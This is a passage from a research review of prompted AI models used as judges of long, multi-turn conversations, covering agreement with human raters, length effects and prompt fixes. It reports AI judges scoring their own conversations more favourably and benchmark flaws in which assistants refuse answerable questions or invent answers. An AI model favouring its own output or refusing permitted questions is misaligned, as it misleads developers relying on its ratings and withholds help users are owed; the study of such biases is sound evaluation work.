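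Agreement with people was lowest for counselling. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that tries to draw out a client's own reasons for change. Two experts with clinical psychology backgrounds rated 120 sessions generated by six models. GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5 rated the same sessions, and the table shows how well each model's ratings correlated with the experts'.

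| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Psychological depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The empathy result is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because correlation says little about agreement when nearly every session gets a 5. On sessions written by GPT-5-Nano, the two judges' average empathy scores were 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. The experts' averages for two of the other models were similarly high, at 4.97 and 4.95.

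The judges' failure on adherence is harder to excuse, because the experts agreed well about it, with a kappa of 0.79. Meng's team suggests that judges can assess observable things such as progress but miss subtler ones. That doesn't explain adherence very well, because parts of it can be counted. The method's coding manual recommends that more than 70% of a therapist's questions be open. In GPT-5-Nano's sessions only 6.9% were, yet the judges gave them 4.71 and 4.94 for adherence. The sessions did meet other targets, such as two reflections for every question, so they didn't necessarily deserve a low score, but a judge that had counted the open questions would probably not have given them nearly full marks.

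### Where judges come close to people

The best figures come from *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests AI systems that take part in spoken conversations. Each system replaces one named participant in a real recording, usually a meeting, and the recordings average 32.6 minutes. A judge reads the transcript with the system's remarks inserted and scores those remarks on qualities such as clarity, relevance and keeping track of who said what. People scored 20 samples from each of five systems. For the final score, the judge's rank correlation with people was 0.90 with Gemma 4 31B as the judge and 0.85 with Qwen3.5 27B. For separate groups of qualities, Gemma's correlations stayed above 0.84 and Qwen's ranged from 0.73 to 0.77.

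The same model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored only 0.28 on CANDOR. Conversations in both sets last about half an hour, so transcript length alone can't explain the difference. It must come largely from the conversations themselves, the labels or the questions.

The spread in quality is one likely reason. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, and the judge's rating is always the human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of *e*. The correlation between them is

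$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

If the judge's typical error is one point, the correlation is 0.32 when the conversations are similar in quality (*s* = 0.34) and 0.89 when they range from dreadful to excellent (*s* = 2), even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

Many of the *MultiTalk* samples were easy to tell apart. Moshiko, one of the five systems, speaks only English, so a judge can easily mark it down in Chinese conversations. It averaged 0.36 out of 100 in those conversations, and a variant of it averaged 0.14. The best system averaged about 16 on the same conversations, and the human participants whose places the systems took averaged 69. The 100 samples also come from all five systems, so a judge gets credit for scoring a generally worse system lower than a better one, even if it can't rank the samples from a single system.

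Spread is unlikely to explain everything. By the formula, a rise from 0.28 to 0.85 would require quality to vary more than five times as much relative to the judge's errors. The labels probably matter too, because people in *MultiTalk* rated a participant's remarks from the outside, as the judge did, while the CANDOR speakers reported how the conversation had felt. Spread also can't explain the judges' failure on the flight calls, because people saw clear differences there that the judges missed.

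Burdisso and colleagues compared judges with the human ceiling more carefully. They had 36,278 dialogues in which an assistant follows a set procedure until a hidden instruction makes it deviate. People had checked 428 of these, and the team wanted a judge that could check them all. They tried 13 combinations of model and prompt on three tasks. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched on did best, but they excluded it because it had written the dialogues. They chose Qwen3.6 35B, which agreed best with people among the remaining models, and then used it to judge two tasks that had played no part in the choice.

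On these two tasks, 25 conversations had more than one human annotator. Agreement on how well the assistant followed its procedure was 0.70 between the judge and a person and 0.48 between two people. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for numerical ratings. On whether the planted fault was present, agreement by a similar measure was 0.71 between the judge and a person and 0.59 between two people.

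With 25 conversations, these differences mean very little. The 95% interval around the 0.59 runs from 0.28 to 0.86. Across the study, 70 conversations had several annotators, and human agreement on the two questions was 0.66 and 0.69, almost the same as the judge's. Burdisso's team claims only that the judge is within the range of human agreement, which seems right.

The judge had two advantages that most judges lack. It had the procedure as a numbered list of steps, which specified what a good conversation should contain. The dialogues also varied widely in quality, from those that went wrong at the start to those that never did. When the judge rated every dialogue in the collection, it rated an intact one above a broken one 96% of the time, similar to the 90–94% that the best judges achieved on CANDOR's clear pairs. The faults it missed were mostly the least visible ones, such as an assistant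 switching to a closely related procedure.

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, also conclude that models can reliably stand in for human judges, but their study covers only single replies. Two people and two models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were given 20 unfinished conversations and rated three possible next replies to each, one from the original human speaker and two from dialogue systems.

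Averaged over the three sources of replies, the correlation between the two people's ratings was 0.44, and those between a person and a model ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The models therefore agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other. None of these correlations is very high, although the paper describes them that way. One of the two people was also an author, and there were only 20 replies per source. With so few replies, a single correlation of 0.44 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.74. The tests found no significant differences among the judges' correlations, but they could have detected only large ones.

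The study was stricter than *MultiTalk* in one respect. Zhang and Traum calculated correlations separately for each source of replies, so rating the human replies higher overall, as all four judges did, could not raise the correlation. People gave the human replies an average of 3.85 out of 5 and the models gave them 4.08, while the replies from the two systems averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. Pooling the sources would probably have produced a higher correlation.

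### The same judge on turns and on dialogues

In 2023, Lin and Chen found that an early Claude model agreed with people more about whole dialogues than about single replies, the opposite of what we would expect if whole conversations were harder to judge. They used FED, a collection of chats with human ratings of both. They also compared Claude with older automatic methods, and had ratings of complete dialogues from DSTC9, an earlier challenge.

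DynaEval uses a trained network that represents the whole dialogue as a graph, and FlowScore tracks how information develops over the conversation. USL-H combines three trained models that evaluate single replies. GPTScore uses the probability that a language model such as GPT-3 assigns to a text. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings of overall quality.

| Method | FED, single replies | FED, dialogues | DSTC9, dialogues |
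|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Claude | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| DynaEval | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| GPTScore | 0.38 | 0.54 | – |
| USL-H | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| FlowScore | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Claude's correlation with human ratings was 0.20 higher for FED's dialogues than for its single replies. DynaEval and GPTScore, two very different methods, improved by similar amounts. This suggests that the gain comes from FED's dialogue ratings being easier to predict, not from Claude being especially good at judging whole conversations. The ratings may be less noisy, or the dialogues may differ more in quality. On DSTC9, Claude's correlation fell to 0.17, and no other method did better. The choice of dataset mattered far more than whether the judge was rating a reply or a dialogue.

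The newer evidence is less direct. In *ToolTurns*, GPT-OSS agreed better with people when it judged one request (0.68) than when it rated the whole dialogue (0.53). But it judged whether the request had succeeded, whereas it rated the dialogue's quality on a five-level scale, so the questions differed as well as the level of judgement. In King and Flanigan's paper, GPT-5 mini reached a kappa of 0.87 on whether a single message asked the user for information, compared with 0.70 and 0.51 for whole dialogues. But the single-message question is much simpler, and a different model judged the whole dialogues.

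For the dialogues with planted faults, the same judge and the same people identified the turn where the fault began and rated how well the assistant had followed its procedure overall. Agreement on the turn was 0.82 between the judge and a person and 0.89 between two people. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.70 between the judge and a person and 0.48 between two people. Both the judge and people found the overall rating harder, and the drop in agreement was larger between people. In this small sample, the judge fell slightly short of people in locating the fault but not in rating the conversation.

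Splitting a conversation into pieces can also create errors. The success judge in *ToolTurns* gets only the part of the dialogue that belongs to one request, including what the assistant looked up for it. If the assistant correctly reuses information it found for an earlier request, the source is missing from the judge's input, and the judge may count the answer as unsupported. All nine assistants had lower success rates on follow-ups than on first requests, and the drop was between 2 and 16 points for the second follow-up. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of that drop is real and how much comes from hiding the earlier turns from the judge.

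## Where do prompted judges go wrong in a long transcript?

A low agreement figure doesn't show what went wrong. The judge may have overlooked the almonds in turn 9, or it may have stopped following its instructions because the transcript was so long. Two benchmarks help separate these causes. One tests judges on short conversations that contain a known flaw, and the other tests them on increasingly long texts.

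### Finding one hidden flaw

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations in which a user asks an assistant about a machine learning paper, a biomedical research text or a company's annual report. For each pair, they randomly chose one of seven failure types and one of seven kinds of user, such as a sceptical or misinformed one. GPT-5.5 planned both conversations turn by turn before writing them.

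In the worse conversation, exactly one reply has the flaw, and that reply has to match the others in tone and length. In the better one, the user creates the same opportunity for the flaw, but the assistant avoids it. For instance, if the flaw is an invented answer, both users ask something the source doesn't cover, and the better assistant admits that it doesn't know. A judge can't identify the worse conversation from the user's question alone.

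| Failure type | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims it can't answer although the source contains the answer | 140 |
| Evasion | Writes around the question and leaves out the central fact | 108 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the source doesn't contain | 104 |
| No clarification | Picks one reading of an ambiguous question without asking | 103 |
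| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with its own earlier, correct statement | 88 |
| Instruction forgetting | Breaks a restriction that the user set early on | 79 |
| Disorganised answer | Buries the answer among other correct details | 30 |

GPT-5.5 also checked the results. It looked for conflicts in each plan, confirmed that the flaw appeared in the intended turn and nowhere else, and compared every other factual claim with the source. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The team then dropped 118 pairs on which all the judges got the same result and 17 that people had found faulty or ambiguous in an audit of 120. It also dropped the hardest 5% of the rest, where labelling errors were most common, leaving 652 pairs.

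The judge reads the source and both conversations. It names the better conversation (*y*), the flawed turn in the other one (*r*) and the failure type (*t*), and gets credit only if all three match the true values, marked here with a star:

$$c = \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y} = y^* \land \hat{r} = r^* \land \hat{t} = t^*\right]$$

A judge gets credit only if it identifies the right conversation, the right turn and the right type of flaw. With two conversations of three turns each and seven types of flaw, blind guessing would succeed once in 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 attempts, or 2.4% of the time. In one pair, the user asks whether some "little indicator things" in a paper on image-generating networks are learned. The worse assistant explains what they do but claims that it can't tell whether training adjusts them, although the paper says training doesn't. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, chose the right conversation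 and turn but called the flaw evasion instead of unnecessary refusal, so it got no credit.

The team rated 21 judges in the way that chess players get Elo ratings, with each pair of conversations as an opponent. A judge wins by getting full credit. The ratings *R* of the judge and the pair give the judge's chance of winning:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{pair}} - R_{\text{judge}})/400}}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1,959, and GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest, 762. The table converts four judges' ratings into their chances of judging an easy pair and a hard pair correctly. The easy pair is rated 849, the median for refusals and for fabricated answers, and the hard pair is rated 1,525, the median for missed clarifications.

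| Judge | Rating | Chance on the easy pair | Chance on the hard pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,695 | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 762 | 38% | 1% |

The choice of judge therefore matters a lot, and a higher price doesn't reliably mean a better judge. Gemma 4 31B, the open model that agreed so well with people in *MultiTalk*, came sixth at less than a tenth of the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two GPT-OSS models came last, which is a reason for caution about the *ToolTurns* results, because *ToolTurns* used a judge from that family.

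Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh, although it was Anthropic's leading model at the time. The team suspects that it deliberates too little, as it wrote an average of 549 tokens per comparison, against 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four rewritten prompts didn't raise it to its predecessor's level. But long deliberation doesn't guarantee good judging, since several middling judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per comparison.

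These conversations are short, so a weak judge's failures here can't be due to a long transcript. The only pair the paper prints in full has three turns per conversation, and the instructions to GPT-5.5 ask for replies of two to five sentences. Only self-contradiction and instruction forgetting require the judge to compare one turn with another, and they account for 167 of the 652 pairs (26%). A judge can find the other flaws by comparing one exchange with the source. The ratings therefore mostly measure how well a judge finds one subtly bad reply among a few good ones.

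### When every flaw is "evasion"

Weak judges tended to answer "evasion" whenever they had to name the failure type. Evasion is the right answer for about 17% of the pairs, but judges at the bottom of the ranking chose it up to roughly 58% of the time, 41.6 percentage points too often. The weakest judges hardly used "no clarification" at all, choosing it about 15 points too rarely. This is probably why GPT-OSS 20B does even worse than blind guessing on the hard pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were within 2 points of the true share for every type, so a capable judge can tell the categories apart.

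In some of these errors, the judge detected the flaw but misnamed it. An assistant that refuses to answer has also evaded the question, and the paper calls GPT-OSS 20B's reading of the indicator example defensible. A default answer can also be correct by luck. On a pair about Monsanto's annual report, all 21 judges correctly named the flaw as evasion. GPT-OSS 20B got full credit on that pair, while GPT-5.5, which had written both conversations, chose the wrong one as better.

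Skill at naming the failure type can't explain the whole ranking, because the order of the judges barely changed when the team stopped requiring the type (the rank correlation was 0.97). The weak judges must also have been worse at finding the right conversation and turn.

A similar problem arises when none of a judge's categories fits the fault it finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in judge read each test conversation, which had 5 to 9 user turns, and marked it pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge could also add a note about a suspected bug, and did so for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation, and the judge recorded 113 of those problems under brand voice.

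None of the 125 notes caused a conversation to fail the company's automatic quality check, because the check didn't use the judge's ratings. It covered only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The "one in five" in the title is the share of recurring problems that this check caught, so it describes the whole system more than the judge.

The judge's notes suggest that it can catch flaws that depend on several turns, since a judge can only recognise a wrong cart or a mishandled confirmation by following the order across turns. The paper concludes instead that the judge catches flaws in single replies and misses those that depend on several turns. But many of the notes may have been false alarms. Two people labelled 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), while the judge left notes on 57%.

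### Judges do better on conversations they wrote

GPT-5.5, which had written the conversations, came second in the *RankJudge* ranking. To find out how much this helped, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

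The paper calls this self-preference, but a model's bias towards its own style can't fully explain the result, because the same model wrote both conversations in every pair. A model may recognise a flaw more easily when the flaw matches its own interpretation of the category. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses the same model to generate and judge test conversations will overestimate how well it judges.

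*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures favouritism more directly, in medical conversations. Eight models each ranked a set of conversations that included their own, and a model counts as biased if it ranked its own higher than outside judges did. The outside rankings are needed because a model may prefer its own conversations when they really are better. As Claude Opus's conversations improved, for example, it went from choosing its own 51.6% of the time to 88.4%, yet it scored them more harshly than outside judges did.

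On average, the eight models favoured their own conversations, whether these had 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns. The bias didn't consistently grow or shrink with the number of turns, so at these lengths it is separate from the difficulty of judging a long transcript.

### What happens as the text gets longer

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested how the length of a text affects judges. Their benchmark gives a judge a question, a text of up to 128,000 tokens and two replies, and asks which reply is better. Other items ask the judge to rank up to four replies. The team first tested four judges. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic 70B and Selene Mini 8B had already been trained as judges. Each judge did two tasks, one with questions about a single document and one with reasoning over an artificial long text. Each task had 150 items in each of seven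 length bands.

Below 1,000 tokens, most of the four judges did well, and Skywork-Critic got almost every document question right. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below chance (50%), and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 got none of the reasoning items right. Qwen3 8B did nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter judges, so size didn't help much.

The team read the judges' answers and found two common errors. Sometimes the judge ignored the long text or the required answer format. Other times it gave an explanation that contradicted its verdict, such as arguing that the first reply was better and then choosing the second. The team infers that these models can evaluate replies to some extent, but with a long input they often fail to follow the instructions or to give a verdict that matches their reasoning.

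A judge that guessed would get about half of the items right, so the score of 0% almost certainly means that most answers were unusable and counted as errors. Suppose a judge gives a usable verdict on 60% of the items and is right on 75% of those. Its accuracy is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, which is below chance even though its usable verdicts are well above chance. The paper attributes many of the below-chance scores to badly formatted answers.

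Even in 2025, some models scored higher on longer texts. On the benchmark's full set of paired replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.9% at 4,000 tokens and 80.9% at 128,000, and Qwen2.5 72B rose from 61.4% to 80.8%. Length itself is unlikely to make texts easier to judge, so the items at different lengths probably differ in other ways. For example, about a quarter of the items at 4,000 tokens concern safety, but none at 32,000 or more do. Gemini got only 37.9% of the safety pairs right, which may explain part of its rise.

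Some labels are also doubtful because the team used automatic metrics to decide which reply was better. For summaries, these included a version of ROUGE, which counts shared words, so a judge that disagrees with the label may well be right.

The larger gap is that the benchmark contains no conversations to judge. In each item, the judge assesses replies to a question about a long text, usually a document or a collection of documents. It has to find the relevant passage, but it doesn't have to rate dozens of replies or notice that a user has changed their mind. The results show that long inputs disrupted many judges from 2024 and 2025, but they don't establish at what length a judge of conversations fails, or whether current judges fail at all.

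### Newer judges on long inputs

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) tested newer judges on 243 items from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 got 81.3% right without reasoning and 82.7% with it. Only 59 of the items were in the shortest band, at 4,000 tokens. Even if GPT-5.6 got all of those right without reasoning, it must have got about 75% of the longer ones right, so its accuracy did not fall to chance across the longer items as a whole.

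Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%. Opus's result is surprising because, with reasoning, it was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 on three sets of short replies. Subramanian counted unanswered items as wrong, so missing answers rather than bad judgement could explain some of the gap.

Length still hurts some other judges. Subramanian mainly studied decision models, which answer fixed questions about a text by giving probabilities and don't write anything. Two of them, Jev and pplx-decider, were statistically tied with GPT-5.6 without reasoning on five sets of short replies, but each scored only 70.8% on the long items. Jev fell from 78.0% at 4,000 tokens to 61.0% at 32,000, although the score at 32,000 comes from just 41 items. A good result on short replies is weak evidence that a judge can handle long ones.

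Most tests of judges use short replies. The texts in existing benchmarks typically average under 500 tokens, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Half an hour of conversation is around 5,000 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. The texts in the paper's own benchmark average more than 9,000 tokens, but they are documents, not conversations.

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) provides some direct evidence from conversations. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 judged transcripts of spoken conversations between AI models. Five human experts watched recordings of 100 of these conversations and answered the same question as the judges about 140 speakers, choosing yes, partly or no. Opus 5 matched the experts' majority on 89.3% of the speakers and Sonnet 5 on 85.0%. The experts agreed with one another 77–88% of the time. The comparison again slightly favors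 the judges because they were measured against a majority verdict.

Gemma 4 31B's results on the half-hour transcripts in *MultiTalk* also suggest that a good current judge can handle conversations of that length, at least when the question is clear and the differences are large. But neither study put the same flaw into a shorter and a longer version of one conversation, so we still don't know how much accuracy a judge loses with each extra turn.

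### Taking part and reading are different tasks

There is much stronger evidence that models get worse when they take part in long conversations. *RankJudge* cites *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that even leading models get much worse over several turns as their unreliability compounds. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports a similar decline with real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25 points over the same turns.

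These figures don't measure a judge's accuracy. An assistant that misunderstands the first question may build its next answers on the misunderstanding, but a judge reads a finished transcript and has no earlier answers of its own to build on. Length is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in the medical dialogues, because every model had already got worse by the second question, when the transcript was still short. Follow-up questions may be harder to answer.

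*TurnWise* (2026) deals with that last problem by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single request. If the reply from the conversation wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model worse. A similar test for judges would place the same bad reply after two turns and after twenty, and check whether the judge still finds it.

Assistants and judges both have to use details the user gave many turns earlier, so a model that misses a user's nut allergy when planning a dinner may also miss it when judging a dinner plan. That is a reason to test judges on such cases, but we can't estimate how much worse judges get in long conversations from how much worse assistants get.

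### Three kinds of error

Judges make three kinds of mistakes. They may miss the evidence, weigh it badly, or express a sound assessment badly in the scores or categories they have to use. A judge of the dinner conversation with the almond biscuits can make all three.

| Error | What the judge does | How to recognise it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | Gives a 5 because it doesn't connect the almonds with the allergy | It can't name the bad turn when asked | A stronger judge, or a prompt that has it list the user's requirements first |
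| Wrong weighing | Notices the almonds but prefers this conversation to a safe, curt one | It names the fault and still picks the worse conversation | Clearer priorities, or training on people's verdicts |
| Wrong use of the scale | Ranks this conversation below the safe one but gives it a 4 where people give a 1 | Its order is right and its scores are wrong | A correction fitted to human scores |

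Prompted judges can miss the evidence in a long transcript. In *LongRM*, they sometimes ignored the text, and in *RankJudge*, they sometimes chose the wrong turn. More detailed scoring instructions won't help a judge that hasn't noticed the fault.

Judges most visibly weigh evidence wrongly when style and substance favour different replies. On one of Subramanian's sets of single replies, GPT-5.6 was 11.3 points less accurate when the more elaborate reply was the worse one than when it was the better one, and Haiku 5.5 was 19.2 points less accurate. The developer's instructions can cause the same error. In *ToolTurns*, the quality rubric gave too little weight to failed requests, even when the judge had recognised the failures.

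A judge can score too leniently or too harshly without changing how the models rank. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three judges scored 22 models on multi-turn dialogues. Qwen 3.6 was systematically more lenient than the other two. For example, it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 76.4, while GPT-5.2 gave it a 67.7. Yet the judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.98. A developer who only wants to know which model is best could use any of the three judges, but with a pass mark of 70, Opus 4.6 would pass with Qwen as the judge and fail with GPT-5.2.

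Züfle and colleagues found a similar problem with single conversations. Qwen2.5 consistently scored the CANDOR conversations too low, although it put nearly all the clear pairs in the right order. Given transcripts, it ranked conversations almost as well as Qwen3.5. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which also depends on how closely the scores themselves match, was only 0.07. Qwen3.5 used the scale much more as people did, and its alpha was 0.25.

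Categories and answer formats can cause the same trouble as a numerical scale. The coffee company's judge, for example, noted the cart problems but had no suitable category for them. A judge that argues for one reply but then picks the other may also have gone wrong only when giving its answer, although a model's written explanation doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its verdict.

A score alone often can't show which error a judge made. *RankJudge* also had its judges rate 100 pairs one conversation at a time, from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the sound conversations over 4 points more than the flawed ones on average, while the three weakest judges gave them less than 1 point more. Those three may have missed most of the flaws, or noticed them and been reluctant to give low scores. Stretching their scores over a wider range would help if they had noticed the flaws, but if they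 had missed them, it would only make the differences between equally good conversations look larger.

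## How much can better prompts, examples and score correction recover?

A developer can try to fix a prompted judge without changing its weights by adding examples or instructions to the prompt, splitting up the task, using several judges, or adjusting the scores afterwards. Which of these can work depends on the error. Adjusting the scores won't help if the judge missed the almonds. If it detected them but uses a 4 as a bad mark, telling it to read more carefully won't help.

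### Labelled conversations in the prompt

Jia and colleagues tested few-shot prompting with Falcon-7B-instruct, a small open model from 2023, on four public collections of dialogues that people had rated from 1 to 5. Each prompt held zero, one or four labelled examples. The team drew the examples at random or retrieved dialogues similar to the one being judged. The table shows results for one retrieval method, BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for defective and sound dialogues.

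| Collection | Macro F1, no examples | Macro F1, one example | Macro F1, four examples | Rank correlation, no examples | Rank correlation, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPE | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| ReDial | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SGD | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Four examples improved results on CCPE and MultiWOZ, at least partly by making the judge less lenient. People had rated 31 of the 50 CCPE test dialogues as defective. The judge labelled 17 defective without examples and 33 with four. On 100 MultiWOZ dialogues, its count rose from 32 to 54, against 55 for people. (These counts are derived from the paper's precision and recall figures.) So the examples brought the judge's threshold for a defective dialogue roughly in line with people's. It is less clear that they helped it tell good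 conversations from bad ones, because the rank correlation on CCPE barely changed and the gain there amounts to eight more correct verdicts.

A single example made the judge more lenient on all four collections, no matter how the team chose it. On SGD, one random example cut the number of defective dialogues the judge caught from 30 to 4, out of 48.

SGD is also the collection where zero-shot prompting beat every few-shot setting. Without examples, the judge called 47 of the 100 dialogues defective and people called 48 defective, so there was no leniency to correct. With four examples, the judge called 54 defective, still close to the human count, but its rank correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.06. SGD's dialogues average 26.7 turns, more than those in the other three collections, and Jia's team suspects that the model couldn't process such long prompts well.

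Current models can read far longer prompts, but whole conversations are still inefficient examples. Four half-hour conversations would add about 28,000 tokens to a prompt and provide only four ratings, perhaps only one of them low. The rating also doesn't show which of several thousand words led to it. A conversation rated 1 might contain thirty replies, so the problem is harder to locate than in a single reply of a few sentences.

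Retrieval doesn't save much labelling either. The system needed a pool of about 450 labelled examples to find four good ones for each CCPE dialogue, and a developer with that pool could use it for fine-tuning.

Examples can hurt models that reason before answering. *MedUPS* (2026), which tests models on uncommon medical cases, reports that five examples with answers but no reasoning lowered accuracy for every open model and both frontier variants. The examples probably encouraged the models to reason less, since accuracy dropped most for models that otherwise reasoned most. Examples that include the reasoning might have worked better, but *MedUPS* didn't test them. Labelled dialogues also usually come with only a score, so using them as examples could make a judge less accurate in the same way.

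### Reasoning before the rating

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the rating can't influence it. Jia and colleagues compared the two orders on Amazon's internal dialogues, again with Falcon-7B-instruct. The judge's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.10 when it rated first and explained afterwards, and 0.23 when it analysed the dialogue first. When it rated first, its explanations didn't always match its ratings, and it labelled nearly every dialogue defective. It recognised only 1% of the sound dialogues that way, compared with 39% when it analysed first.

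The two prompts differed in more than order. The analysis-first prompt also listed four things to examine, including the user's goal and feedback, and asked about the overall quality of the dialogue, while the rating-first prompt told the judge to "rate the response". Some of the gain may therefore come from a better description of the task.

For newer judges, the benefit is mixed. Züfle and colleagues compared direct questions with prompts that first ask for a summary or for answers to survey questions. A prompt with these intermediate steps was best for all three models when they were given audio, but for only one model in four when they were given transcripts. A summary can help a judge that loses track of the evidence, but it can also leave out an important remark.

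### Better instructions

*RankJudge*'s default prompt already asks for an analysis before the verdict. After Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh with this prompt, Tang and colleagues read the model's wrong verdicts and wrote four new prompts to prevent such errors. One explained two categories that Opus tended to confuse with evasion, noting, for example, that a self-contradiction counts even if it concerns a side remark. Another told the judge to weigh two or three candidate categories against each other before choosing. A third added strict decision rules to this comparison, and a fourth asked for step-by-step reasoning. None made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 was with the default prompt.

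Most of the new advice was about how to label a flaw. It could help a judge that detected a contradiction and mislabeled it as evasion, but not one that missed the contradiction.

The paper concludes that Opus 4.7 has reached a "capability ceiling" that prompting can't raise. It also suggests that the model deliberates too little, but the team left thinking at the provider's default for every judge. If too little deliberation is the problem, they found the limit of that setting rather than of the model. Running the same prompts with more thinking would test this.

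That default may have meant no thinking at all. A post by MPT Solutions quotes Anthropic's release notes for Opus 4.7: "Requests with no thinking field run without thinking." Opus's 549 tokens per comparison also had to cover the written analysis, which leaves little room for hidden deliberation. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* does recommend asking for more thinking in the prompt, but Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that such requests are sensitive to wording and treats the effort setting as the main control. Even that setting might not have helped at the time. Tang's team sent its calls through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, and OpenRouter ignored its standard effort setting for these Claude models until 22 June 2026. (A separate verbosity setting did work.)

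But thinking can't easily explain the whole gap. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Sonnet 4.6 also ran without thinking unless the request enabled it, yet it still beat Opus 4.7. The experiment shows that four rewordings failed on one model at one setting. The team's practical advice to try another judge before tuning the prompt is better supported than the idea of a ceiling, because some of the judges that beat Opus 4.7 were cheap.

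Instructions can help more when they specify what to look for in a particular conversation. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken multi-turn dialogue, has a written rubric for each item. People and six prompted judges used these rubrics to grade the same replies, which gave 1,712 verdicts to compare. The judges' agreement with people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for o4 Mini. A rubric for the dinner conversation might read "the dessert contains no nuts", and a judge given this line doesn't need to find the allergy in turn 1.

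Somebody has to write the rubrics, though, so they suit a fixed set of test conversations better than a stream of new ones. The human graders followed the same rubrics as the judges, so the high kappas show that models can apply a rubric to a reply, but not that the rubric covers what makes a conversation good.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), which studies interviews that assess candidates' empathy, communication and ethical judgement, presents a more favourable view of prompting in general. It suggests that structured prompts may be an alternative to fine-tuning on large amounts of data. Its prompts also rivalled specialised models on ASAP, a benchmark of student essays. Essays have no turns, so that result is only weak evidence about judging whole conversations.

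### Judging a conversation in pieces

If a transcript is too long, a judge can read it through a sliding window that covers turns 1 to 5, then turns 2 to 6, and so on. Züfle and colleagues used windows to compare pairs of half-hour CANDOR recordings. The judge compared snippets from the two conversations, and the conversation that won more of these comparisons won overall.

All three audio judges did worse this way than the rule that picks the longer transcript. The best of them, Qwen3-Omni, ordered 76.6% of the clear pairs correctly, compared with 86.6% when it scored each complete recording separately. The windows may not be the only cause of the drop, since comparing snippets side by side also encourages position bias.

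Windows can repair errors that come from overloading the judge, but they hide any fault that spans distant turns. Two turns appear in the same window of *w* turns only if they are fewer than *w* turns apart. If the window moves forward one turn at a time through a dialogue of *n* turns, the share of all pairs of turns that ever appear together is

$$\frac{(w-1)(2n-w)}{n(n-1)}$$

In a 30-turn dialogue, 25% of all pairs of turns fit within a 5-turn window, and 52% fit within a 10-turn window. In the dinner conversation, the nut allergy is in turn 1 and the almond biscuits are in turn 9, so a window must cover all nine turns of the conversation to include both.

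Counting how many windows each conversation wins creates a second problem. The dinner conversation has seven three-turn windows, and only the last contains the biscuits. Even a judge that knew about the allergy would mark the conversation down in only that window, so the conversation could still win the other six and the comparison.

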